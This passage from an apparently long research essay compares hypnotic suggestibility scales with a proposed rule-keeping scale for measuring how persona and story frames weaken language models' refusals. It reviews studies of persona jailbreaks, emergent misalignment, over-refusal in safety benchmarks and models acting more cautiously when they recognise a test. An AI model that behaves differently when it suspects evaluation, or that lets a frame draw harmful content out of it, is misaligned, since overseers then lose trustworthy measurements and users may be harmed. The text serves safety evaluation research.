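Newer scales have given less consistent results. In *Can hypnotic suggestibility be measured online?*, Palfi, Moga and colleagues (2019) retested 71 students on the Sussex-Waterloo scale, some within about six months and others after at least a year and a half.

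| Score | Retest correlation, short delay | Retest correlation, long delay |
|---|---|---|
| Behavioural | 0.65 | 0.37 |
| Subjective | 0.81 | 0.56 |

We would not expect suggestibility to be less stable over two years than over 25. The small sample probably explains much of the discrepancy, because the long-delay figures are very uncertain. The plausible range for the subjective score is 0.21 to 0.78, which includes the 25-year result, while the upper limit for the behavioural score, 0.67, is just below that result. The subjective score was also more stable at both delays, which is another reason to prefer it.

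Suggestibility is a stable trait, but ordinary personality tests mostly don't detect it. Its correlation with absorption, the tendency to become engrossed in things, is about 0.3, and usually disappears when researchers measure absorption outside a hypnosis study. Imaizumi and Suzuki found a correlation of 0.22 between suggestibility and a tendency towards unusual perceptions and beliefs. These links are too weak to estimate anyone's suggestibility from a questionnaire, so researchers have to give people suggestions and observe how they respond.

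### Compliance, or an ability

*Revisiting the domain of suggestion* (Stein, Faerman and colleagues, 2025) provides some evidence against the objection that suggestibility scales mainly measure how willing people are to do as they are told. It combines 55 correlations between pairs of scales. Some scales use direct suggestions, like those on the Stanford scale. Others are indirect, and most of these measure how readily people accept misleading questions, such as one that assumes a suspect wore a red shirt.

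Scales of direct suggestion correlated with each other at 0.62 on average, but with indirect scales at only 0.07. Responses to misleading questions mostly reflect compliance, so if hypnotic scales also measured mostly compliance, the correlation between direct and indirect scales should be much higher. Someone who gives in to a police officer's leading questions is therefore not especially likely to feel their arm stiffen under hypnosis, although people commonly call both responses suggestibility.

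Compliance may still have an effect. Stein and colleagues accept that some people pass direct suggestions by acting them out, and only one of the studies they analysed corrected for this.

In 92% of the pairs of direct scales, one scale came with a hypnotic induction, so the correlation of 0.62 is further evidence that an induction has little effect on who responds. An induction does raise scores by about 1.5 points out of ten on average, according to an earlier meta-analysis cited by Palfi and colleagues. But people score slightly higher on the Phenomenological Control Scale than on the hypnotic scale it came from. Schiltenwolf, Schreiter and Lush (2026), in *Norms for a German version of the Phenomenological Control Scale*, suggest that some people hold back when they think responding would show them to be gullible, and respond more freely when it looks like a skill.

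These results fit the idea that suggestibility is an ability people can use in many settings. Response expectancy may still be part of the explanation, because people who expect to respond to one scale probably expect to respond to another. A correlation between two scales can't separate the effect of ability from the effect of expectancy.

### Different ways to score eight

Barnier and colleagues point out that a person can pass eight items out of twelve in 495 different ways. The items probably don't all measure the same thing, so highly suggestible people with the same total score may be suggestible in different ways.

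In 2005 Woody, Barnier and McConkey analysed the responses of more than 600 people to 23 suggestions from the Harvard and Stanford scales. A general factor affected responses to all of them, so people who passed one suggestion tended to pass others. Responses also depended on four narrower factors, one each for motor suggestions, motor challenges, perceptual changes and amnesia. Of two people with the same general suggestibility, one could therefore be better at hallucinating and the other at forgetting.

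In an earlier brain-imaging study, Szechtman and colleagues selected two groups with similarly high suggestibility scores, but only one group could hallucinate sounds under hypnosis. The groups also differed in their experience and brain activity. Selecting people by total score alone would have mixed the two groups together.

High scorers may also differ in how their responses feel. Terhune and colleagues (2016) found one group whose responses felt more involuntary and another whose responses felt more effortless. It is less clear whether these are separate types or two ends of a continuum. The existing scales are a poor way to find out because, according to Barnier and colleagues, their items cover too narrow a range and pass-or-fail scoring treats every response as all or nothing.

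### The rubber hand

If suggestibility is a general ability, it should predict what people experience outside hypnosis. The rubber hand illusion has become the main test case. An experimenter hides a participant's real hand from view, then brushes it and a visible rubber hand at the same time. Many people begin to feel the touch on the rubber hand, and some feel that the rubber hand belongs to them. In the usual control condition, the brushstrokes are out of sync, which weakens the illusion.

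Lush, Botan and colleagues (2020), in *Trait phenomenological control predicts experience of mirror synaesthesia and the rubber hand*, tested the rubber hand illusion on 353 people who had also taken the Sussex-Waterloo scale. Suggestibility accounted for about 9% of the variation in how strongly people reported the illusion. They concluded that people may partly create the illusion to match what they think the experiment requires.

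They had also tried to change participants' expectations by telling some of them that the illusion would be stronger when the brushing was out of time. This didn't noticeably change those expectations, so the experiment couldn't show that expectations caused the illusion.

In *No specific relationship between hypnotic suggestibility and the rubber hand illusion*, Ehrsson, Fotopoulou and colleagues (2022) objected that suggestibility predicted reports in the control condition just as well. When they subtracted each person's control rating from their illusion rating, the relationship with suggestibility disappeared. The data were 5.7 times more likely if there was no relationship than if there was one. Even the least suggestible quarter of participants reported the illusion. They argue that suggestible people give higher ratings to strange experiences in general, but that the illusion itself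 comes from how the brain combines sight and touch.

Replying to this critique, Lush and Seth (2022) argued that the control condition isn't a fair comparison, because people expect less to happen when the brushing is out of time. This difference in expectations was about the same at every level of suggestibility. More suggestible people could meet the expectations by creating the experience, while less suggestible people could meet them by adjusting their answers. Subtracting one condition from the other would then hide the effect of suggestibility.

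This reply explains the missing relationship and identifies a real problem with the control condition. But it assumes that less suggestible people adjust their answers by about as much as more suggestible people change their experience, and there is no independent evidence that they do. *Multisensory Integration Dominates Hypnotisability and Expectations in the Rubber Hand Illusion*, a later reanalysis, offers the simpler possibility that suggestibility raises ratings by a similar amount in both conditions. On the current evidence, the scale predicts how strongly people report odd bodily experiences in a laboratory, but not how much the timing of the brushstrokes affects those reports.

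### Who benefits from treatment

Hypnotherapists would like to use the scales to predict which patients hypnosis will help. In their meta-analysis *The impact of hypnotic suggestibility in clinical care settings* (2011), Montgomery, Schnur and David found that more suggestible patients benefited more, but suggestibility accounted for only 6% of the variation in outcomes. They questioned whether testing patients was worthwhile.

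That figure corresponds to a correlation of 0.24. If both suggestibility and outcomes follow a bell curve, about 58% of patients with above-average suggestibility would have an above-average outcome, compared with 42% of patients with below-average suggestibility. A clinician who turned away the less suggestible half would still be refusing many people whom hypnosis would have helped.

A recent trial shows how hard such a small effect is to detect. Siewert, Brinkhaus and colleagues (2026), in *Hypnotic suggestibility as a moderator of treatment response*, found no sign that suggestibility affected how much people with depression improved. But only 24 people in the hypnosis group had complete data, which gave the researchers about a one-in-five chance of detecting a correlation of 0.24. To detect it reliably, they would have needed 134 people.

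### What a score needs before it counts as a trait

A tester can read out ten suggestions and add up the responses, but the total describes a lasting characteristic of the person only if the scale meets several requirements. The scales used with people meet some of these requirements better than others.

Scores have to vary, because a scale can't distinguish between people if nearly everyone passes or fails every item. The items also have to agree somewhat, so that people who respond to one tend to respond to the rest. Psychologists often express this agreement as a reliability coefficient, where values near 1 mean close agreement. *Effect of hypnotic suggestion on cognition and craving in smokers* reports that the manual for Stanford Form C gives a coefficient of 0.85, but Zhang and colleagues found only 0.63. Individual items can be much weaker than the whole scale. In the German version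 of the Phenomenological Control Scale, the arm-rigidity item has a correlation of 0.60 with the other items, compared with 0.14 for the suggestion to press a key later and forget the instruction.

A scale must also rank people in roughly the same order when researchers retest them, and its ranking must roughly match those from other scales for the same trait. In *The Elkins Hypnotizability Scale*, Kekecs, Bowers and colleagues gave 230 people both their scale and Stanford Form C, and found a correlation of 0.86 between the scores. Without this agreement, a score might depend on the wording of one script.

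The score then has to reflect something other than compliance or a habit of giving high ratings. It should also predict something that isn't on the scale, better than it predicts a suitable control condition. The human scales are weakest here, as the dispute over the rubber hand illusion shows.

Researchers have to recheck these properties whenever they use a scale with a new population. Schiltenwolf and colleagues translated an established scale into German and obtained almost the same average and spread of scores as the original. They still don't consider the German version fully validated, because they haven't yet retested anyone or compared the scores with other measures, and translation can change how people understand an item.

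## Could a similar scale profile language models?

Adapting a human scale for language models is a far bigger change than adapting it for German speakers. The new scale could keep the same method, but its items would have to test whether a frame makes a model break a rule it otherwise follows.

The nearest existing instrument measures how far personas shift a model's moral opinions, which is different from what this scale would measure. It shows how easily a score called "susceptibility" can mislead.

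### Moral opinions from a hundred personas

In *Moral Susceptibility and Robustness under Persona Role-Play in Large Language Models*, Costa, Alves and Vicente (2025) gave 15 models the Moral Foundations Questionnaire. This standard test of how much weight people put on care, fairness, loyalty, authority and purity has 30 scored items, each rated from 0 to 5. Every model answered every item ten times as each of 100 personas, giving 30,000 answers per model. The researchers set the temperature to 0.1, which allows very little randomness in word choice.

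They wanted to separate two kinds of variation. A model's ratings can vary when it plays the same persona again, and they can vary from one persona to the next. For persona p and question q, let μ_pq be the model's average rating and σ_pq the standard deviation of its repeated ratings. The first measure, moral robustness, is

R = 1 / σ̄

where σ̄ is the average of σ_pq over all personas and questions. If a model's repeated ratings typically vary by 0.1, its robustness is 10.

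The other measure, moral susceptibility, compares the personas' averages:

τ_q = √[ (1/|P|) Σ_p (μ_pq − μ̄_q)² ]

S = (1/|Q|) Σ_q τ_q

Here μ̄_q is the average rating for question q across all personas, |P| is the number of personas, and |Q| is the number of questions. Suppose there are only two personas, a nun who averages 4 on a question about purity and a punk who averages 2. The overall average is 3 and both personas are one point away from it, so τ_q is 1. S is the average of τ_q over the 30 questions.

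Robustness ranged from roughly 3.3 for DeepSeek V3 and the two Grok 4 models to 108 for Claude Sonnet 4.5, about a 33-fold difference. Model family accounted for 96% of the variation in the logarithm of robustness. The formula exaggerates the gap between models because it divides by a number that can be close to zero. In rating points, the typical variation was about 0.01 for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and 0.3 for DeepSeek V3.

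The most susceptible model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, scored 1.04, only 1.6 times as high as the least susceptible. The paper names Llama 4 Scout as the least susceptible in one place and GPT-4o Mini in another, but the two are effectively tied in its table of exact values, at 0.667 and 0.663, with standard errors of about 0.03 and 0.04.

The two measures had a correlation of −0.03, but with 15 models the plausible range runs from about −0.5 to 0.5, so they could still be moderately related. Fifteen models are also too few to rule out an effect of model family on susceptibility. Family accounted for 54% of the variation in susceptibility, although this wasn't statistically significant. This weakens Costa and colleagues' suggestion that post-training determines robustness while pretraining determines susceptibility, which they based partly on the lack of clear differences in susceptibility between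 families.

### Why a changed rating is not a lost refusal

Moral susceptibility measures how much a model's moral answers vary across personas, not how easily the model can be jailbroken. The personas have different moral views, so a model that plays them well should give different answers. A model with a susceptibility of zero would be ignoring the instruction to play a part. The score is therefore closer to Sarbin's aptitude for role-taking than to a weakness. It also doesn't depend on the direction of the change, so a persona that makes the model stricter raises the score as much as one that makes it laxer.

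Above all, no item requires the model to produce anything harmful. When a model still refused to give a rating in character after repeated attempts, Costa and colleagues dropped that persona from the model's results. Dropping it was reasonable because their formula needs a complete set of ratings, but this removed the only refusals in the data.

Other research suggests that questionnaire answers are a poor substitute for behaviour. In *The Personality Illusion*, Han, Kocielnik and colleagues (2025) gave 12 models an agreeable persona, then measured how agreeable the models rated themselves and how often they changed an answer to match a user's opinion. Self-ratings clearly predicted whether a model had the persona, with a regression coefficient of 3.95, but answer changes barely predicted it, with a coefficient of 0.03 that varied from −0.05 to 0.32 depending on how the persona was written.

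This means that a model's self-description can shift a lot while its behaviour hardly changes. It isn't evidence that personas are harmless, because the jailbreak results of Lu and colleagues show that they can change behaviour a great deal.

Questionnaire answers and refusal failures can also change by different amounts when developers train a model further. In *Objective Matters*, Vennemeyer, Pandey and colleagues (2026) trained models on harmless data in six ways. They measured refusal failures and agreement with questionnaire statements that express narcissistic, manipulative or callous traits. Both tended to get worse with more training, but with one method the questionnaire answers drifted clearly while refusal failures stayed fairly low.

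### A scale made of harmless rules

A scale relevant to refusal has to count broken rules, and the rules can be as harmless as the one in the password game. Each item would give the model a rule and then a request that could lead it to break the rule. An easy item might forbid the model to mention the colour of the castle gate, then ask a question that gives it little reason to do so. In a harder one, a player would ask for the password directly. In the hardest, the player might need the password to finish a long game the model has been helping with. Like the suggestions on the Stanford scale, the items should range from ones that nearly every model passes to ones that few do.

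The model would get each item many times in both forms, plainly and inside a frame. It would also get a benign control in both forms, such as a question about the depth of the castle's well, which no rule protects. If the model stops answering questions about the well inside the frame, the frame has confused it or made it less helpful in general, and we can learn little from its failure to reveal the password.

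The controls deal with another problem too, which Meyer, Garcia and Wulff (2026), in *Apparent Psychological Profiles of Large Language Models are Largely a Measurement Artifact*, demonstrated with personality tests. A good test of anxiety includes statements like "I worry about things" and others like "I keep my cool". An anxious person agrees with the first kind and disagrees with the second. Someone who just likes high numbers agrees with both. Meyer and colleagues write a response as

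x = m + k(θ − m) + b + ε

where m is the middle of the rating scale, θ is the trait, b is the bias towards high or low numbers, and ε is noise. The value of k is +1 for statements worded in the direction of the trait and −1 for statements worded against it. Reversing a statement therefore reverses the effect of the trait but not that of the bias.

Average ratings for the two kinds of statement correlated negatively in nearly 21,000 people (−0.69 to −0.82, depending on the trait) but positively in 56 models (0.61 to 0.81). Meyer and colleagues attribute 81 to 90% of the variation between models to bias, compared with 9 to 16% of the variation between people. Five models gave the same number for every statement. On a rule-keeping scale, the equivalent bias is a habit of declining, which looks like excellent rule-keeping unless the scale also tests whether the model will discuss the well.

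It is much easier to score whether a model keeps a harmless rule than whether it gives a harmful answer. A program can check whether an answer contains the real password, and a false password counts as keeping the rule. *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* (Nayan, Sampath Kumar and colleagues, 2026) tested 140 combinations of model and framing on harmful requests. It found 21 significant effects when a language model judged the answers, but only one when a program looked for keywords.

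Frames too mild to work as jailbreaks would be enough to separate models if the items were well graded. Testers could publish the items and a general description of the frames while keeping the exact wording private. This would avoid spreading wording that could be used in jailbreaks and make it harder for developers to train models on the test. Some framed versions should contain neutral text of the same length instead of a persona or story, since a long prompt may by itself make a model less likely to follow a rule.

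The main weakness of both this design and the password game is that their rules come from instructions. A model might give up a password readily and still refuse dangerous requests firmly. The scale's developers would have to establish whether a model that breaks instructed rules is also more likely to comply with dangerous requests.

### Two models and two rankings

Suppose model A breaks the rules in 2% of plain attempts and 20% of framed ones, while model B goes from 30% to 60%. B's rate rises by 30 percentage points and A's by 18, so B seems more suggestible.

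The result is different in log-odds. The odds of an event with probability p are p/(1 − p), and the log-odds are the natural logarithm of that. The shifts are

A: ln(0.20/0.80) − ln(0.02/0.98) = 2.51

B: ln(0.60/0.40) − ln(0.30/0.70) = 1.25

In other words, the frame multiplied A's odds of breaking a rule by about 12 and B's by 3.5.

Percentage points are more useful to a company that has to deal with the leaks. If it receives 1,000 framed requests a day, the frames cause 300 extra leaks with B and 180 with A. (To choose between the models, it should compare total leaks, 600 with B and 200 with A, which clearly favors A.) Log-odds are more useful to a researcher who wants to know how strongly a frame affects a model's tendency to keep rules. Percentage points measure this poorly because if a model already breaks the rules 80% of the time, that rate can't rise by more than 20 points, however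 strong the frame.

However, log-odds are very sensitive to rare events. In 100 plain attempts, A would break the rules about twice. If it broke them only once, its shift would be 3.21 instead of 2.51, and if it never did, the shift would be infinite. With 500 independent attempts of each kind, the margin of error would run from about 1.8 to 3.2 for A and 1.0 to 1.5 for B, enough to tell them apart.

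A tester should publish the plain and framed rates along with any difference between them, because the difference alone can hide a real effect, as the rubber hand dispute showed.

### Grading the items

Item response theory, a method from educational testing, uses one set of answers to estimate both the level of each test-taker and the difficulty of each item. The version that safety researchers mostly use gives the probability of passing an item as

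P = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(θ − b)))

Here θ is the test-taker's level, b is the item's difficulty, and a is the item's discrimination, or how sharply the chance of passing rises around that difficulty. A model whose level equals the difficulty passes half the time. If a is 1, a model whose level is 2 points above the difficulty passes 88% of the time.

On the proposed scale, passing would mean keeping the rule. The level and the difficulty act on the log-odds, so a frame could be represented as an amount δ subtracted from the log-odds, a(θ − b). Each model's estimated δ would be its suggestibility, separate from how well it keeps rules in general. In the example, δ is 2.51 for A and 1.25 for B.

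The formula also shows why items have to vary in difficulty. An item gives a²P(1 − P) of information about a model, which is largest when the model passes half the time. An item that a model fails only 2% of the time gives about a thirteenth as much. Existing safety tests have many such items. In *Efficient Safety Benchmarking via Item Response Theory* (2026), Spagliardi, Silva and colleagues report that 67 of 77 models scored above 95% on a set of 1,000 hostile prompts.

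Their analysis still spread those 67 models over a wide range of estimated levels, from 1.19 to 6.06. The spread is useful if the items are well calibrated, but the finest distinctions depend on very few failures. A score of 99.9% on that test means one unsafe answer, just as A's score in the example could depend on a single leaked password.

### Whether the items measure one thing

A total score makes sense only if the items have something in common, and existing safety tests don't have enough in common to justify one. Fonseca Rivera, Shah and colleagues (2026), in *Item Response Theory for AI Safety*, analysed eight benchmarks with up to 192 models. A single underlying factor explained 47% of the variation in the models' estimated levels, while three explained 77%. The researchers call the three factors refusal strictness, truthfulness and contextual harm, though they accept that the data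 don't clearly show whether there are two factors or three.

Two of the harmful-request benchmarks ranked models almost identically, with a correlation of 0.89. Both correlated strongly and negatively (between −0.67 and −0.77) with a benchmark that rewards answering harmless requests that look harmful, so models that refused more harmful requests also tended to refuse more of these harmless ones. A combined score would therefore mix appropriate caution with over-refusal, which is another reason to keep the results for benign controls separate.

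Rule-keeping items might also split into groups. A model could be good at keeping secrets but bad at avoiding a forbidden word, much as some highly suggestible people can hallucinate sounds and others can't. Finding such groups requires testing many models, and few are available. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues had complete data for 134. Of their original 192, 36 belonged to the Qwen family, and closely related models add less information than unrelated ones.

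Small samples also make items look more discriminating than they are. When the researchers fitted their formula separately to two halves of the models, the 25 items on one benchmark that discriminated most in the first half kept only 28% of their discrimination in the second. Adding statistical assumptions that limit extreme estimates raised this to 68%.

Even excellent agreement between items doesn't show that a scale predicts a model's behavior. In *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report–Behavior Gap Across 25 Models*, Contreras (2026) wrote 300 items about habits that matter in language models, such as refusing too much or adding unwanted disclaimers. Each of 25 models answered every item 30 times. The items formed five groups with reliability coefficients of at least 0.93, better than the Stanford scale usually achieves. People then rated what the same models wrote.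 Across the five traits, the models' self-descriptions had an average correlation of only 0.09 with those ratings.

For guardedness, the trait closest to refusal, the correlation between models' self-descriptions and people's ratings was −0.14. Unreliable ratings don't explain this, because people's ratings of guardedness agreed quite well with those of language-model judges, at 0.63. Claude Opus 4.6 described itself as far less guarded than average, but people rated it as slightly more guarded than average.

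*AI Psychometrics* (2026) is more favourable to psychological tests. It reports that responses from GPT-3.5, GPT-4o and Llama 3 met its criteria for several kinds of validity, and that newer models did better than their predecessors. But Contreras shows that answers can meet strict statistical standards and still fail to match behaviour. A scale of how well models follow rules should therefore record their behaviour rather than ask them to rate themselves.

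### Rewording and updates

If a person retakes a suggestibility scale after 25 years, a similar score is impressive, but a model whose parameters haven't changed is almost guaranteed to score similarly, apart from random variation in its answers. Rewording the scale and giving it to a new version of the model are more demanding tests of stability.

Results on wording are mixed. In *Do Psychometric Tests Work for Large Language Models?* (2025), Jung, Lutz and colleagues gave 17 models tests of sexism, racism and morality. The morality test was the questionnaire that Costa and colleagues used. Most models answered rephrased items about as consistently as people do. Reversing the order of the answer options made answers much less consistent, and on the sexism test Qwen 2.5 7B gave the same answer only 19% of the time. The review *From Prompts to Constructs* (2025) cites experiments in which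 trivial changes, such as relabelling the options, altered more than 70% of a model's answers.

A scale that counts leaked passwords has no answer options to reorder, but its results could still depend on the format of its items. In Contreras's study, direct questions about a habit and items based on a scenario produced unrelated rankings of the models, with an average correlation of −0.07. A rule-keeping scale would need at least two full sets of items and frames, written by different people, that rank models in roughly the same order.

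Model updates may be a bigger problem. Moral susceptibility was 0.70 for DeepSeek V3 and 0.79 for its successor, V3.1. The difference is only about twice its standard error, but it is nearly as large as the typical spread among the 15 models.

In *Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment* (2026), Costa and Vicente used the same two measures to study the effects of further training. They trained four models on insecure computer code, a kind of training known to cause misbehaviour well beyond coding. Susceptibility rose by 70% on average, more than the gap between the most and least susceptible of the original 15 models. Robustness fell by 75%, but it also fell by 60% after training on secure code, so a drop in robustness is a poor warning sign. They repeated the experiment on GPT-4o using a personality questionnaire. Susceptibility rose by 88% after training on insecure code and by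 only 1% after secure code.

This suggests that susceptibility could help detect harmful training, and it weakens the idea that pretraining determines susceptibility. But the rise doesn't necessarily mean that personas gained more influence. After training on insecure code, GPT-4o gave the lowest or highest rating 73% of the time, up from 19%. When a model stops using the middle of the scale, its personas' average ratings can move further apart even if it distinguishes the personas no better. Costa and Vicente interpret the change as the personas becoming coarser. Other harmful datasets raised susceptibility in two Qwen models by only 4 to 16%.

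A published score should therefore apply only to the version of the model that was tested. Testers also need to check that they still have that version, because a provider can change the model behind a name without announcing it. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues compared answers to 500 selected items with earlier records and correctly identified 13 of 14 distinct models.

### Predicting failures under new frames

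The most important requirement is that the score predicts refusal failures under frames not used to build the scale. Otherwise, it only records how models handled the frames used to build it.

To test this, researchers could estimate each model's δ using some kinds of frame, such as games and professional settings, and set aside others, such as historical fiction. They would then measure the models' harmful compliance under the unused frames, using an established set of requests in a secure setting, and compare it with δ. The score should predict the increase in harmful compliance better than two simpler measures, each model's refusal rate when asked the same requests plainly and its general capability.

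Nobody has published a test like this. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues write that safety evaluation "has barely scratched the surface" of the evidence needed to show that scores predict anything outside the test. Results from related questionnaires are not encouraging. Jung and colleagues found that models with lower scores for sexism and racism tended to show more of both in reference letters and housing advice. But those questionnaires asked for opinions, and a scale based on behaviour has a better chance of predicting what a model does outside the test.

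The number of models again limits what researchers could find. With 15 models, a correlation has to exceed about 0.51 to be statistically significant. Researchers would need about 85 models to have an 80% chance of detecting a correlation of 0.3, which would be respectable by the standards of human suggestibility. They would need more if many of the models were closely related.

### Models that recognise a test

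Like Orne's volunteers, models can react to cues that they are being tested. Nayan and colleagues gave 35 open-weight models harmful requests with various labels. On average, the models complied with 18.0% of requests when given no label, 13.2% when told that a grader would assess the answer, and 12.2% when told that the situation was real. Calling the situation hypothetical raised one model's compliance by 30 percentage points. When the researchers ran identical harmless prompts twice, the results differed by only 0.14 points on average, so these effects are not noise.

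Telling a model that it is being graded had nearly the same effect as telling it that the situation is real, so we can't determine from a low rate of compliance which of the two a model has inferred.

Nayan and colleagues also found that the models best at telling tests from ordinary conversations were the least affected by the framing of harmful requests, with a correlation of −0.79. The relationship remained when they controlled for model size. The training that makes models better at reading context may also make them harder to manipulate, or these models may have recognised the experiment and behaved cautiously. If they did recognise it, a suggestibility scale might partly measure how well models detect that they are being tested.

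Asking models whether they noticed they were being tested wouldn't settle whether they had. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau, 2026) found that in each of six open-weight models, activations in at least one layer distinguished test prompts from real users' messages better than chance. Yet at least 93.9% of each model's answers gave no sign that it had recognised a test, and the internal signal hardly predicted which answers would. The signal may partly reflect format, since benchmark questions look different from chat. Nayan and colleagues found that several models' apparent skill at spotting tests disappeared once format no longer revealed which prompts were tests.

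Heidari and colleagues describe an outside evaluator that declined to assess a frontier model's alignment because the model mentioned being tested so often that the results would have been unreliable.

Fonseca Rivera and colleagues tried a control that resembles Orne's simulators. They told models that they were being evaluated and should be as cautious as possible, then checked whether a statistical test could detect these models. The test flags improbable patterns, such as failing easy items while passing hard ones. At a threshold that would wrongly flag 10% of ordinary models, it detected at least 80% of the models that were cautious only on certain items. It detected only 35% of those that were cautious throughout, because a model that is careful about everything looks like a safer model. Comparing a model's scores with its own earlier results detected 84% of this second group. This comparison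 works only if the earlier results were honest, and the researchers didn't try it on models trained to evade detection.

Developers can get around this problem with harmless items, but not with dangerous requests. A developer could put the rules into a real game that people play for fun, count how often the model gives away the password, and compare that with its score on the scale. If the model keeps the password secret much more often in the test than in the game, the scale is measuring how the model behaves when tested.

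## Where the comparison with hypnosis fails

A suggestibility scale for models could be useful even if persona jailbreaks worked nothing like hypnosis. Using theories of hypnosis to explain these jailbreaks is harder to justify, because the theories assume many things about people that may be false of models.

Riva and colleagues end their review by listing differences between a hypnotised person and a language model. The person has a body, emotions and a lifetime of memories, and learned through continuous contact with the world, whereas the model learned from a fixed collection of text. They also state flatly that a model has no inner world. Nobody knows whether that is true, and Marks and colleagues call it plausible, though highly uncertain, that AI systems have conscious experiences or moral status. Most of the listed differences don't count against a particular theory, because a difference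 is a problem only if it removes something the theory needs. A network without a body could still have learned how a role is played, for instance.

### An arm that rises by itself

*Hypnosis in psychotherapy, psychosomatics and medicine*, an overview of the field, treats involuntariness as one of the two criteria of hypnosis. A persona jailbreak succeeds when the model supplies the harmful content, and nobody has established that models feel anything like involuntariness when they do so.

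This problem is most serious for Kirsch's theory and cold control theory, which are both meant to explain responses that seem to happen by themselves. It affects Sarbin's and Spanos's theories less, because much of what they wanted to explain was behaviour.

The best reply is that researchers can measure effects of a sense of agency without asking people about it. In experiments that Lush and Dienes review, people press a key that sounds a tone, then report where a fast-moving clock hand was at the moment of the press or the tone. They place the press later and the tone earlier than when each happens alone, so the two seem closer together in time. Demand characteristics have less influence on this effect, called intentional binding, because nobody mentions control. The effect isn't a pure measure of agency, though, because it also appears after passive movements if people believe the movement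 caused the tone.

G. and Lindsey (2026), in *From Simulation to Enaction*, found a similarly indirect sign in models. They measured entropy, which is how widely a model spreads its probability over the possible next tokens:

H = −Σ p log p

Entropy measures how uncertain a model is about the next token. It is 0.69 when two tokens are equally likely and 0.06 when their probabilities are 99% and 1%. Five models answered the same 20 prompts, and each then read all five sets of answers. Every model had its lowest entropy when reading its own answers. Across model sizes, the effect was missing in models with about 2 billion parameters and largest in those with about 70 billion. Large models therefore process their own words differently from another model's, even when nobody asks who wrote them.

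Models can also answer questions about whether they meant to say something. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026) tested this by making a model answer with a randomly chosen word, then asking whether it had meant to say it. Models typically called the word an accident. But when researchers added a representation of the word to the model's earlier activations, Claude Opus 4.1 more often claimed to have intended it, and made up a reason why it had come to mind. Adding the representation after the word had no such effect.

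This is almost the reverse of hypnosis, in which a person intends a movement but experiences it as unintended. Here the model accepted as its own a word it hadn't chosen. A closer counterpart would be a model that chose an answer in character and then denied choosing it.

Even that would be hard to interpret. Lederman and Mahowald (2026) found in *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic* that models can detect that something has changed their activations without reliably identifying what, and that they tend to guess common, concrete words such as "apple". Macar, Yang and colleagues found in *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* that detection is strongest when a model plays the assistant persona it was trained to play. A model playing someone else, as in a persona jailbreak, probably reports on its own states less reliably.

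### Consent, and a developer who isn't there

Volunteers know that someone is about to hypnotise them and have agreed to it. A jailbreak involves a third party, the developer, who has trained the model to withhold what the user wants and takes no part in the conversation.

Riva and colleagues compare hypnosis with prompt injection, in which text placed in a model's input overrides its earlier instructions. They list informed consent among the ethical safeguards of hypnosis. In Spanos's theory, however, agreement also helps cause the response, which depends on a shared definition of the situation. That definition may not be shared in a jailbreak, because the user may present an attempt to get working information as a game. This difference therefore weakens the comparison most for Spanos's theory.

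Models also seem unlike Sarbin's student, who stopped responding to hypnosis after her father objected. Persona jailbreaks would rarely work if developers' rules restrained models as effectively as her father's objection restrained her.

Defenders of Spanos can reply that a situation can shape behaviour even when one side has misrepresented it, as when Rowland passed off a rattlesnake as rope. Similarly, a model may cooperate in what looks like ordinary fiction, which its developer wants it to help with. This reply preserves the theory but changes it from an account of cooperation to one of deception. If the reply is right, a frame should lose much of its effect once the model has clear evidence of what the user really wants.

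### The poisoner on stage

An actor can play a poisoner without hurting anyone, but a model that writes working instructions in a poisoner's voice has still supplied them. Shanahan and colleagues expected this problem to grow as models gained the ability to send email or use bank accounts. If a model gets someone to send money to a real account, that person is harmed even if the model was only playing a part.

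Role-taking theory can still explain why the model answers in character, but it explains less well why the answer contains information that works. Unlike an actor, a model writes its own lines, so it is closer to a novelist, who can create a convincing poisoner without including a working recipe. Something besides the role must lead the model to include accurate details. This fits the safety relay experiments, in which instructions about what to write added more to harmful compliance than the persona did.

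Sarbin's defenders could answer that some roles call for accuracy. A model has learned from its training text that chemists get chemistry right, so when it plays a chemist, it may give correct details because a chemist would. If so, an expert character should give more accurate harmful answers than an equally malicious character with no knowledge of the subject, when the rest of the prompt is identical.

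### A self behind the part

Sarbin's theory assumes a person whose self-image can fit or clash with a role. If the Assistant is itself only a role, a persona jailbreak replaces one role with another, and there may be no self behind either role to resist the change.

Marks and colleagues describe several views of what lies behind the Assistant. The "operating system" view is that the network is like a neutral simulation engine, and only the characters it simulates have goals. The "shoggoth" view, named after a fictional monster, is that the network has alien goals of its own and uses the Assistant as a mask. The "router" view falls between these and holds that training adds a simple mechanism for choosing which character to play. Sarbin's theory fits the operating system view worst, because the engine has no goals that would favor one character over another.

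The evidence is mixed. Outside a conversation, trained models mostly behave like base models. When Marks and colleagues left the usual chat formatting off a request for a poem about cats, Claude Opus 4.6 continued the request as if it were part of a computer file.

But some of the Assistant's preferences appear even where the Assistant isn't speaking. In one test, a user's message said that a coin flip would choose between a task Claude Sonnet 4.5 likes and a harmful one it dislikes, and stopped just before the result. The model continued the message with the result that led to the preferred task 88% of the time, and the other result 1% of the time. Across 50 versions of the test, the base model typically gave the two results about equal probability. Claude Sonnet 4.5 also always changed the subject when it had to continue a document about making a biological weapon, even though the document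 had no Assistant in it.

These results support Sarbin's theory, because they suggest that training leaves something that a new role can conflict with. They also count against the idea that refusal belongs only to the Assistant. One explanation from Marks and colleagues is that the Assistant's traits carry over to the other characters.

G. and Lindsey had Llama 3.1 70B write in eight personas and then read the results in each of them. Entropy was lower when the reading and writing personas matched, and lowest when both were the default Assistant. They suggest that post-training moves a model from simulating a character towards "enacting" it, in which the model treats the character's words as its own actions.

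Familiarity is a less dramatic explanation. Post-training consists largely of practice at being the Assistant, so the Assistant's words should be the easiest for a model to predict. An actor who has played one part for twenty years would also find those lines easiest, without having become the character. G. and Lindsey think that familiarity contributes, and they found that training on other writers' examples was enough to produce some self-recognition. Sarbin's theory might require only familiarity, since a practised part can interfere with a new one, but familiarity alone would give the model much less of a self than his student had.

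### One subject, copied a thousand times

Sarbin's theory explains responses by differences in aptitude, and cold control theory by differences in awareness of intentions. Any theory that relies on such lasting differences between individuals is hard to apply to language models. Testing a thousand copies of a model amounts to testing one subject a thousand times, and its developer can retrain it next month, which may change the trait being measured.

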